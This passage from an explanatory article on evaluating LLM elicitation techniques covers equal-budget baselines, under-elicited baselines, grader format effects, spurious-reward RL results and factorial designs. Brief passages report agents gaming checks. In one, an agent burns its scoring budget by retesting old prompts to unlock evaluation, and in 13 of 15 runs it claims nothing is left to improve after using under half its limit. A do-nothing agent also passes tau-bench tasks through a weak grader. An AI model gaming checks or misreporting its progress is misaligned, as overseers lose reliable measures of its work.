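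Having the model check its own answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, asked GPT-4 to judge its own answers to the school-level problems in GSM8K. It accepted 99.2% of the right ones but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rejected 2.9% of the wrong ones.

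### Simple methods catch up in 2024

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much the performance of elaborate prompting methods depended on their larger budgets. They tested several methods on 100 questions sampled from each of five sets, allowing at most 20 calls to the model or 10,000 tokens per question. Majority voting used 20 independent answers. Multi-agent debate used 18 calls, with six copies of the model answering and then revising over three rounds after reading one another's answers. Reflexion, in which the model criticises its failed attempt before trying again, used up to 19 calls.

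At equal budgets, voting usually beat both methods, and on HotpotQA it did about as well. Debate's first round is identical to voting because it consists of six independent answers, but from the second round on, debate gained less from each further call than voting did. The copies' answers became more alike with each round, and the researchers suspect that the copies were settling on shared mistakes. Independent attempts can't converge in this way because none of them can influence another.

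In the same year, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for coding agents on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Each problem came with a few example tests for checking programs. The "retry" baseline ran GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when a program passed these tests. The "warming" baseline did the same but raised the randomness setting over successive attempts. The paper compared these baselines with three published agents: LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution step by step; LATS, which searches through alternative solutions; and Reflexion. The table gives averages over five runs, all with GPT-4.

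| Method | Solved (%) | Cost of all 164 problems ($) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6 | 1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 | 2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | 2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3 | 6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | 3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0 | 134.50 |

LDB scored 3.7 points higher than a single attempt and 0.1 points higher than the warming baseline, which cost less than half as much as LDB. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared the agent it proposed with any of their repeated-attempt baselines on HumanEval. They concluded that whether debugging and reflection help with writing code was still an open question. They also argued that even evaluators who don't care about cost should control for it, because retrying alone can raise accuracy.

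This is strong evidence about HumanEval but weaker evidence about agents in general, because HumanEval's problems are short, GPT-4 already solved nine in ten of them, and every problem had example tests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that elaborate methods may be more useful on harder programming tasks.

### One long thought or several short ones

The question came up again with models that reason at length, because a long chain of reasoning can use as many tokens as several short answers. Ma and colleagues compared the two using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. They switched reasoning off by filling the model's reasoning block with one sentence saying that it had finished thinking. To equalise token use, they set a token limit and forced the model to answer when it reached that limit.

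On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% with reasoning off and 28.9% with it on, at a budget of about 700 tokens. Below roughly 3,000 tokens, turning reasoning off gave better results on most benchmarks. At about 3,500 tokens, the model scored higher with reasoning on when each method had one attempt, but lower on pass@k with two or more attempts. The ranking therefore depended on both the token budget and the number of attempts.

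A reasoning model stopped at 700 tokens has often not finished its working, so the 22-point difference partly measures the harm done by interrupting it. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) has a similar result for a model that answers questions about images. The model scored 68.9% without reasoning, 61.6% with reasoning capped at 1,024 tokens and 76.0% with a cap of 16,000. An evaluator who compared only the 1,024-token cap with no reasoning would conclude that reasoning was harmful.

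Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, kept reasoning on and divided the same number of reasoning tokens in different ways. The options included a vote, a revision after the model had criticised its own answer, and a summary, for which the model read three of its answers and combined them into one. These are the scores, in per cent, for a total of 24,000 tokens on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems:

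| How the tokens were divided | Qwen3-8B, 2024 | Qwen3-8B, 2025 | Qwen3-4B, 2024 | DeepSeek-8B, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 66.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Vote over three calls | 63.3 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| Answer, criticism, revision | 60.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Three answers and a summary | 80.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 40.0 |

The summary did best or tied for best in every column. But each test has only 30 problems, so 13 points is four problems, and a single call with 20,000 tokens scored 73.3% on the first test, higher than one with 24,000. The budgets may not have been equal either. The researchers inserted the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop too soon, which enforces a minimum length but not a maximum. They also counted only reasoning tokens, not the text the model had to read before summarising. The experiment is a good reason to include a summary among the simple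 baselines, but it doesn't establish that a summary is better than a single long call.

### One agent or several

A team of agents makes more calls than a single agent, so the extra calls are an obvious explanation for any gain. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, with the same cap on reasoning tokens for every system. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

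| Cap on reasoning tokens | One agent (%) | Best team design (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.3 |

The smallest cap was too low for any system to reason usefully. At the largest cap, the systems had almost equal average scores but used different numbers of tokens. With DeepSeek-R1-70B on one set of questions, the single agent scored 45.6% using an average of 960 reasoning tokens, while a team that chose among several independent answers scored 45.8% using 3,163.

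Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Agents in a team pass messages to each other, and a message can't contain more information about the right answer than the text its writer worked from. An ideal single agent that reads everything should therefore do at least as well as the team. But real models don't make perfect use of a long or confusing context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a team working in sequence beat the single agent.

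Teams have done badly in customer service too. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared one agent with a team of three: a planner, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The budget favoured the team, whose cap was four times what the single agent typically wrote. The team still did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and subject that passed the researchers' mechanical checks, and tied in the other. However, the planner couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders for changes exactly as written. A better-built team might have done much better.

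The type of task seems to matter more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 configurations with matched computation. Relative to one agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. *PACE* (2026) pools 516 team configurations from nine studies and finds that they scored 2.6 points below their reference baselines on average. More than a third of those configurations come from the study with the worst results for teams. An average over such different tasks is also weak evidence of whether a team will help with any one of them.

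### What to equalise

These comparisons hold different things equal, and a method can win on one measure and lose on another. The number of attempts is the easiest measure to count but often the least informative. Debate's 18 calls are close to voting's 20, but the copies in a debate have to read each other's earlier answers, so each round uses more tokens than the last. Debate looked even worse when Wang and colleagues counted tokens.

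Counting tokens means deciding which tokens to count. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. They capped only the tokens written, because a cap on the total would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same instructions several times. But users pay for reading as well:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × tokens written

In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices and that ratio of tokens read to tokens written, reading would account for 95% of the bill. A team could stay within an output limit and still cost several times as much. Many providers charge less for text they have stored from an earlier call. Yang and Shi found that ignoring this discount would have overstated the cost of one agent by 42%.

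Comparing dollar costs also works when methods use different models, whose tokens aren't equivalent. Kapoor and colleagues' third baseline, "escalation", began with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only when a program failed the example tests. It solved 85.0% of HumanEval for $0.27, whereas LDB with GPT-3.5 solved 80.2% for $0.63. But prices change, so a comparison in dollars can go out of date even if the methods stay the same.

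Comparing methods by elapsed time favours parallel attempts, since ten of them take only as long as the slowest. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Ma and colleagues got 55.8% from parallel answers with reasoning off and 54.1% from one full chain of reasoning, which took nine times as long. A user waiting for a reply would choose the parallel answers, but one who pays by the token would need to compare total tokens first. On formal proofs, which a program can check, parallel attempts matched full reasoning with a quarter of the output tokens and in a seventh of the time.

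Whatever the unit, evaluators should match the resources each method used, not just the resources it was allowed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote 433 reasoning tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Records of use can also be unreliable. Tran and Kiela tested one model with a 10,000-token budget. Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 reasoning tokens, but they estimated that the visible reasoning contained about 359.

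For the Python tool, the team could compare it with a baseline given the same number of tokens to find out whether the tool's design matters, and with one given the same amount of money to decide whether to adopt it. If the two comparisons give different results, the team should publish both.

### A baseline that leaves its budget unspent

Two methods can have the same allowance and still use very different amounts of it, because an agent may decide it has finished before reaching the limit. In an experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out the hidden preferences of a judge, a separate copy of the same model. The agent wrote prompts, a smaller model wrote poems from them, and the judge scored the poems. The agent could request a limited number of scores, up to 10,000 in the largest version, before submitting its final prompt. It used a smaller share of the limit as the limit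 increased.

The researchers then told the agent in a prompt that very high scores were possible and gave it general advice on searching for them. They also added a new scaffold that replaced the agent with a fresh copy whenever it submitted, and passed on its files and a summary of its work. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final result at every budget.

Part of that gain came from using more resources. But the prompt alone raised results without the agent requesting more scores, although the agent wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens. The prompt also revealed that a near-perfect solution existed, a useful fact that the baseline agent lacked.

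The researchers also tried two cruder ways to keep the agent working. When they told it that the final evaluation would unlock only after it had used 95% of its scores, it used them up by retesting old prompts in large batches. When they kept telling it to work harder, it declared in 13 of 15 runs that there was nothing left to improve, after using less than half the limit on average. Handing the work over to a fresh copy of the agent beat both methods, so forcing an agent to use up its scores is not enough to explain the gain.

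With a limit of 1,000, most agents used nearly all their scores anyway, and frequent handovers still helped. The agents now wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens. Per token, their results improved at about the same rate as those of the agent with only the prompt, but they kept going for longer. The handover therefore seems to make the agent more efficient if scores are the scarce resource, and more persistent if tokens are.

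Whether persistence counts as part of the technique or part of the baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone deciding whether to adopt the scaffold should compare it with the agent's normal behavior, including early stopping, since that is what they would otherwise get. Testing the claim that passing on notes improves the search requires a baseline that uses the same amount of resources in a simpler way. The obvious choice is to restart the agent from scratch until it has used that amount, then keep the prompt with the best scores. Choosing the best of repeated attempts is fair here because the judge's scores are available during the search.

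A small change that makes the baseline use more of its budget can reverse a ranking. Tran and Kiela noticed that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote little visible reasoning as a single agent, however large its budget. They added an instruction to list possible interpretations of the question and choose between them before answering. On the harder set of questions, with a cap of 10,000 tokens, the plain single agent scored 33.8%, debate scored 35.4%, and the single agent with the added instruction scored 36.9%. However, the instruction usually lowered the scores of the open model Qwen3-30B.

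### Techniques meant for large budgets

Some people object that comparing methods at equal resources is the wrong test for a technique meant to make a large budget usable. If a simple method stops improving after ten attempts but the technique can benefit from a thousand, a comparison limited to the resources for ten attempts will miss that advantage.

Wang and colleagues found a good example in Tree of Thoughts, which has a model propose several partial solutions, rate them and continue from the most promising. They tested it on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, voting levelled off early at a low score, while Tree of Thoughts solved 76% of 100 puzzles at a cost of about $160. With the weaker GPT-3.5, however, Tree of Thoughts did considerably worse than voting.

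The objection is right about comparisons at a single small budget. But with GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts also outscored the voting method at equal budgets once the budget was large enough, because more votes would not have improved the voting method's score. An equal-budget comparison can use any budget, and a technique designed for large budgets should score higher at those. The evaluator can plot each method's score against the budget and see whether the lines cross.

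A technique held back by a small budget should improve when given a larger one. Yang and Shi removed the budget cap on their team of agents in the three cases where the single agent was weakest. The team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens, so a limited budget was not its only problem.

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have less reason to compare methods at equal cost, because a well-funded attacker won't hold every method to the same budget. They should still run the simple methods at the full budget, since one of them may give the highest score, as ten short runs did on average in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. If a simple method is still improving at the full budget, the evaluator can say which method led at that budget but not which would lead at ten times that budget.

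## When the baseline is set up badly

A simple method can have the same budget as the technique and still lose unfairly if it is under-elicited, meaning an easy fix to its setup would raise its score. If the technique includes that fix, the gain from the fix will look like part of the technique's benefit.

Suppose the grading program in the invented experiment accepts an answer only if it is on its own line. Without Python, the model often ends with a full sentence, and the grader rejects 20 right answers. With Python, the model prints each result on its own line, so the grader rejects no right answers. A grader that accepted right answers in either format would raise the baseline from 50% to 60%, and the 10-point uplift would disappear.

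An under-elicited model can score the same as a weak one, so the evaluator has to try fixes to tell them apart. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests a small fix on several base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The fix is to start the answer with a few characters, such as a full stop, a line break and the word "To". On HumanEval's programming problems, this opening raised Qwen3-4B's score from 73.6% to 80.6%, and a similar one added 18 points to Olmo-3-7B's. The openings tested on Llama-3.1-8B left its mathematics score low. Llama may be weak at mathematics, but a few failed fixes don't rule out that another would work.

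### Answers that the grader misses

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a gain can come from answer format alone. It tested four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. Many public grading programs look for the answer inside a box, a formatting command common in mathematical writing. The base models tended to write something like "The correct answer is B", while the trained models more often put the B in a box.

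Lyu graded the same stored outputs twice, once with public graders and once with a neutral grader that accepts a clearly stated answer in either form. The share of the gain due to format is then

(gain with the public grader − gain with the neutral grader) / gain with the public grader

The average gain was 22.5 points with the public graders and 4.0 with the neutral one, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. That share was 77% when separate language models read the answers instead, and still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

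The effect depends on the models and the test. It was close to zero on free-form mathematics for graders that read only the boxed answer, where both versions already boxed nearly every answer. It also almost disappeared for a pair of larger models trained by another method. Lyu applied some of the graders to tests that the graders' makers don't use them for, so 82% is not an estimate for published results.

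A grader can also misgrade the trained model's answers. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-14B on MATH500, allowing 20 attempts per problem. The instruction-tuned version scored 10.8 points below the base version with the standard grader, but only 0.8 points below with a grader that handles mathematical notation better.

### Other ways to lower a score by accident

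The prompt's format also affects scores. In *OPDArena* (2026), the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3% on MATH500 with plain text and 57.0% with a chat template, the set of markers that divides a conversation into turns. Base models have not learned to use these templates. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their template. Giving both conditions the same prompt can therefore handicap one of them.

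Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the temperature, or randomness setting, and accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Low output limits cut answers off. Moving to a different computing cluster changed one model's score on AIME24 by up to 8 points, though that test has only 30 problems. Leaving worked examples out of the prompt can also lower the score, because the prompt then doesn't show what a finished answer should look like.

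Training can make up for many of these faults. If training rewards only correct answers that the grader can parse, the model will learn to put its answer where the grader can parse it and to finish within the limit. Its score will rise, but a better prompt or a higher limit might have raised it just as much.

### Seven papers and their starting scores

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement learning papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media, and argued that low starting scores made the papers' results hard to interpret. The papers claimed to improve models' reasoning, in several cases with surprisingly weak training signals, such as a single example, the model's own confidence or random rewards.

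The three compared each paper's score for its model before training with other published scores for the same model, either from Qwen's official releases or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. They didn't run any models themselves. In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low by this standard. In quite a few, the other published score for the untrained model was higher than the paper's own score for the trained one. Where a paper described its test settings, the three tried to guess what had gone wrong.

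Chandak and colleagues concluded that people could have got the same improvement without training, by correcting the answer format, the parsing, the temperature or the output limit, or by adding worked examples to the prompt. Qwen's official tests included worked examples, and Chandak and colleagues accepted that comparing them with tests that had none was "not fully fair". But they argued that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

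*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best known of the seven papers, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra training on mathematical text, using several kinds of reward. One was random, giving each attempt a 50% chance of a reward whether or not it was right. The paper reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. The table compares the scores after training with both starting scores.

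| What earned a reward | Score after training (%) | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Chance | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column mixes two test setups, which a reader objected to in the discussion of the essay. A better setup might raise the trained model's score as much as the untrained model's. The model trained on random rewards would then score about 86%, still a gain of 21.4 points.

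The essay's reply to the reader agreed that all the models should ideally go through the same test, but said the papers had apparently not released their trained models. It added that two other papers reported 63.6% and 64.8% for the untrained model. The essay's main point, it said, was to ask whether training really improves reasoning if a change of test settings can also raise accuracy. The reader then suggested the weaker conclusion that the seven papers don't provide enough evidence to be confident in their claims.

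### Whether a better setup lifts both scores

Shao and colleagues' appendix contains evidence against an equal lift. They tested the untrained model with five prompts. It scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, which they had used for their main results, and 55.8% with a short prompt that introduced each question as a math problem. Prompts from two other research groups gave 61.6% and 63.2%. The highest score, 68.8%, came from a passage of placeholder Latin. Filler text similarly raised Claude Opus 4.5's score when the model could not reason in writing.

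They then trained the model with each prompt. The three versions that started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% finished with similar scores, so the better prompts raised the starting score much more than the final one. The untrained model with placeholder Latin in its prompt scored only 2.0 points below the model trained on random rewards, although other irrelevant passages didn't always help.

Hochlehnert and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they ran untrained and trained models with the same software and type of hardware. They tuned the settings for each model and averaged ten runs on the small tests and three on the others. Here are their results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three versions that other groups trained with reinforcement learning, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

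| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

Training still added a substantial 12 to 15 points on MATH500, but that is only about half of the 29.1 points that Shao and colleagues reported for right-answer rewards. It added almost nothing on AIME25, whose problems are newer than the model. Qwen's own version beat all three on MATH500, so it is the relevant baseline for anyone who just wants a good model for such problems.

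The results were worse for models that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests for three such models. In the re-evaluation, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME24 and the trained ones scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, which is not a significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only trained model in this group that showed a robust gain across the tests.

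Rewarding right answers does improve Qwen's base models on MATH500, but by much less than some papers reported. The gain from random rewards is much less certain, because Hochlehnert and colleagues didn't test a model trained that way. The results with different prompts suggest that this gain is well below 21.4 points.

### What random rewards bring out

Even a small gain from random rewards needs explaining, since they contain no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues noticed that the untrained model wrote out Python code in 65% of its answers, although nothing ran the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in over 90%. If its accuracy in each group had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have added

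(0.90 − 0.65) × (60.9 − 28.0) ≈ 8.2 points

so writing code more often can explain only part of the reported gain. A prompt that asked for code raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points with no training at all.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far each training step can change the model. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do, and they now write that gains from random rewards can arise without "genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes two competing explanations and considers the question open. The first explanation is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The second is that random rewards help any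 model that is already strong at the task.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) support the explanation based on strength. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and logic with various rewards. They also checked for leaked problems and found none in the two logic tests in this table (scores in per cent).

| Test | Before training | Box reward | Random reward | Right-answer reward |
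|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Operation (logic) | 27.2 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Puzzle (logic) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 16.8 |

Random rewards helped on Operation, where the model often found a right answer given enough attempts, but hardly helped on Puzzle, where it rarely did. Rewards for right answers helped on all three tests.

However, this experiment may have the same fault as the papers it examines. Its starting score on MATH500 is 40.8%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model. Compared with 64.6%, random rewards made the model worse and right-answer rewards added only 6.4 points. The box reward can't teach a model which answers are right, so its 14.5-point gain suggests that the untrained model was under-elicited. The 10-point gain on Operation raises the same suspicion. On Puzzle, the box reward added nothing, so the 16-point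 gain from right-answer rewards is better evidence that training taught the model something.

### Faults in the training software

When a baseline has to be trained, the training can go wrong before anyone tests it. The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Several groups proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results than the standard sequence. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of that advantage to two faults in the software that trained the baselines.

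The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, the software splits each batch of examples into smaller pieces and adds up the corrections computed from each piece. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed silently dropped the corrections from every piece after the first. The other fault was in a program called OpenRLHF, which averaged the pieces' averages. A piece with 100 tokens then counted as much as one with 900, so each token in the shorter piece had nine times the weight.

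Limozin and colleagues repaired the faults separately and together, then averaged the fine-tuned model's scores over six tests.

| Software | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Dropped corrections repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Independent program (verl) | 53.8 |

The mixed methods ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the more serious fault lowered only the baseline's scores. On software without the faults, the standard sequence averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for the best published mixed method. With Llama-3.1-8B, it led by 22.2 points.

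SRFT, the best mixed method, owed part of its reported advantage to poor baseline settings. Its developers trained their baseline with a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times lower than other groups used. Switching to the other groups' settings raised the baseline's score by 5.5 points and cut SRFT's lead over fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

These results undermine the published comparisons, but they don't show that mixing the stages is useless. SRFT still scored higher on science and general knowledge (62.5% against 59.9%), and nobody had tried a mixed method on top of a properly fine-tuned model. Limozin and colleagues also couldn't confirm how two of the five groups had trained their baselines.

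### Tuning the baseline as hard as the technique

A common remedy is to put as much effort into tuning the baseline as the technique. People who recommend this assume that scores depend partly on how well researchers set up the model, that researchers take more care over their own method, and that if they took equal care over both, any remaining difference in scores would come from the method itself.

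Baseline scores clearly depend on setup, since five prompts produced scores 19 points apart from one untrained model. Researchers plausibly take less care with baselines than with their own techniques, and SRFT's learning rate looks like an example. But carelessness doesn't explain the DeepSpeed fault, which affected anyone who used that mode, and tuning would not have revealed it. Limozin and colleagues confirmed the fault by training the same baseline with independent software.

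Tuning both conditions with equal care may not make a comparison fair, because tuning effort has no natural unit. Ten trials may be plenty for a baseline with one setting and far too few for a technique with six. An old method also benefits from years of other people's tuning, which nobody counts. Equal effort removes an obvious bias, but it can't guarantee that both conditions are equally close to their best performance.

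The rule also needs a limit. Shao and colleagues' prompt asking for code could count as a repair to the baseline or as a rival elicitation technique. If every improvement belongs in the baseline, the Python tool does too. The uplift is then zero by definition, and the baseline no longer shows what happens without the technique.

Every run needs some prompt, temperature and output limit, so a baseline can only leave out one particular technique. Part of the difficulty comes from thinking of it as a model with no elicitation at all. How much to improve the rest of the setup depends on the claim. A team that wants to know whether access to Python causes a gain should make general repairs in both conditions. If the team is deciding whether to adopt Python, the baseline should include the repairs the team would make without it, such as an afternoon's work on the prompt. The claim that training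 gave a model a new ability needs the most demanding baseline, because a single prompt that gets the same result from the model before that training would refute it.

In practice, an evaluator can stop improving the baseline after three checks.

- Match a known published score. If others get about 64% from a model and the evaluator gets 49%, the evaluator should find the cause before testing anything else. The team in the invented experiment has no published score for its own 200 tasks, but it can run a public test through the same software. A match doesn't prove that the baseline is at its best, since the published score may be low too.
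- Spend equal effort on tuning. The team could try ten prompts with Python and ten without, choose each winner on the same tuning tasks, and compare the winners on held-out tasks. Each condition should get the settings that suit it, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for models, and the team should publish the number of trials.
- Fix format failures in both conditions. The team should grade all the stored answers with one tolerant grader and count the unreadable and cut-off answers on each side.

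Counting unreadable answers also lets researchers estimate how much a better grader could raise the score. With Qwen's default prompt, Shao and colleagues' grader could read only 78.9% of the untrained model's answers. If it marked the other 21.1% wrong, perfect reading could add at most 21.1 points. If the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones, the score would rise from 49.4% to about 62.6% (49.4/0.789), close to what other groups measured. That estimate may be too high, since some answers may be unreadable because they never reach a conclusion. Outsiders can check this only if they have the answers, which is why Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish every output along with the trained model.

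## What several baselines show together

You can answer only one question with each uplift, so judging a technique usually takes several, measured on the same tasks. The table below completes the results of the invented experiment. The current setup has reasoning on. The last column shows how far the setup with Python scores above or below the setup in each row.

| Condition | Score (%) | Cost per task ($) | Lead of the Python setup (points) |
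|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| Reasoning off, no Python | 30 | 0.05 | 30 |
| Reasoning off, with Python | 45 | – | 15 |
| Current setup | 50 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Current setup, majority vote over three runs | 57 | 1.20 | 3 |
| Current setup with Python | 60 | 1.20 | – |
| Human experts | 80 | – | −20 |

The uplift is 30, 10 or 3 points depending on the baseline, and all three figures are correct. The 30 points are the joint effect of reasoning and Python, since that baseline has neither. The 10 points are the effect of adding Python to the team's existing setup. The 3 points are Python's gain over a vote among three attempts, which costs the same $1.20 and needs only the model's own answers. Saying that Python raises the score by 30 points would credit it with 20 points that reasoning adds without it.

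The 3-point difference may be due to chance. The Python setup solved 18 tasks that the three-attempt vote got wrong and failed 12 that the vote got right. By the formula for shared tasks, the standard error is 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 8. The team can say that Python beats the current setup, but not that it beats the vote. It also can't say that Python and the vote are equally good, because an 8-point advantage for Python would fit the data. If the true difference is 3 points, the team would need about 1,300 tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result.

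Results should include token use alongside scores, because token use can differ far more than scores do. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares scaffolds running the same model. Their success rates were within 8 points of each other, but the number of tokens they used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

### Points for doing nothing

The floor in the table is 2%, or four tasks. An agent can pass a task without doing anything if the right outcome is to change nothing. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, one customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the grader checks only that the booking database hasn't changed, so an agent that quits immediately also passes.

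*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the shop tasks. An agent that prints all the data does slightly better, with 40% and 9.6%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found a slightly lower shop score for an empty run, which passed 5 of 115 tasks (4.3%).

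Anthropic's tests of the "think" tool also used τ-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 37.0% on the airline tasks without the tool is therefore about what an agent scores by doing nothing. The model may well have solved a different set of tasks, and failed some that doing nothing would pass because it granted requests it should have refused. Even so, the score doesn't show that it solved a third of customers' problems. The 20-point gain from the tool and the longer prompt could come from carrying out more requests correctly or from wrongly granting fewer.

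If both conditions pass the same tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, the floor cancels out of the uplift. The floor still matters for judging how much of a score reflects ability.

### Separating Python from reasoning

Four rows of the table cover every combination of reasoning and Python:

| | No Python (%) | Python (%) | Gain from Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 30 | 45 | 15 |
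| Reasoning on | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Gain from reasoning (points) | 20 | 15 | |

If the two gains added up, the model would score 65% with both reasoning and Python. It scores 60%, probably because it can solve some of the tasks either by running code or by working through them in words. Without the 45% row, the team could not have known that the gains don't fully add up, and would have had to guess whether the 10-point gain also applies to people who run the model with reasoning off.

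Statisticians call this a factorial design. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of the medical literature, defines the main effect of a treatment as the average of its two separate effects, which is 12.5 points for Python. It defines the interaction as half the difference between them, which is −2.5 points here. Other analysts report the whole difference, −5 points, so a paper should state which it uses. The average is of little use to this team, which always runs the model with reasoning on and so will gain about 10 points.

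The 5-point difference is also very uncertain. The 10-point gain has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the 15-point gain has about the same standard error and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval from roughly −4 to 14. Measuring an interaction half the size of the main gain with the same relative precision takes about eight times as many tasks. Most evaluations are too small for that, so a two-by-two table of single scores is not enough to show that two techniques reinforce or replace each other.

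Each added technique doubles the number of combinations. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests all eight combinations of three tools: a specialised translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler, and search. For the combination with no tools, the researchers used a single reply because they considered a loop without tools equivalent to ordinary text generation. McFadyen and colleagues' results cast doubt on that, because repeated submission raised scores even when the model had no other tool. Some of the benefit that the Lean researchers credit to tools may therefore come from the loop.

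*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studies four components, which can be combined in sixteen ways. It tests eight of these combinations, chosen so that no component's main effect gets mixed up with an interaction between two components. This takes half the compute of testing all sixteen, but it can't distinguish some interactions from each other, which is acceptable if the main effects are what matters. Removing one component at a time would have taken even less compute, but it can't separate a component's own effect from its interactions with the others.

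### The share of the gap closed

A gain of 10 points is more impressive when only 12 were available than when 50 were. To allow for this, some researchers report the share of the gap that a technique closes:

share = (technique − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

With the human experts' 80% as the ceiling, the Python setup closes 60% (30/50) of the gap between the model with neither reasoning nor Python and the ceiling. It closes 33% (10/30) of the gap when the baseline is the current setup, and 13% (3/23) when the baseline is the vote. A weaker baseline still makes the technique look better on this measure, so the choice of baseline still matters.

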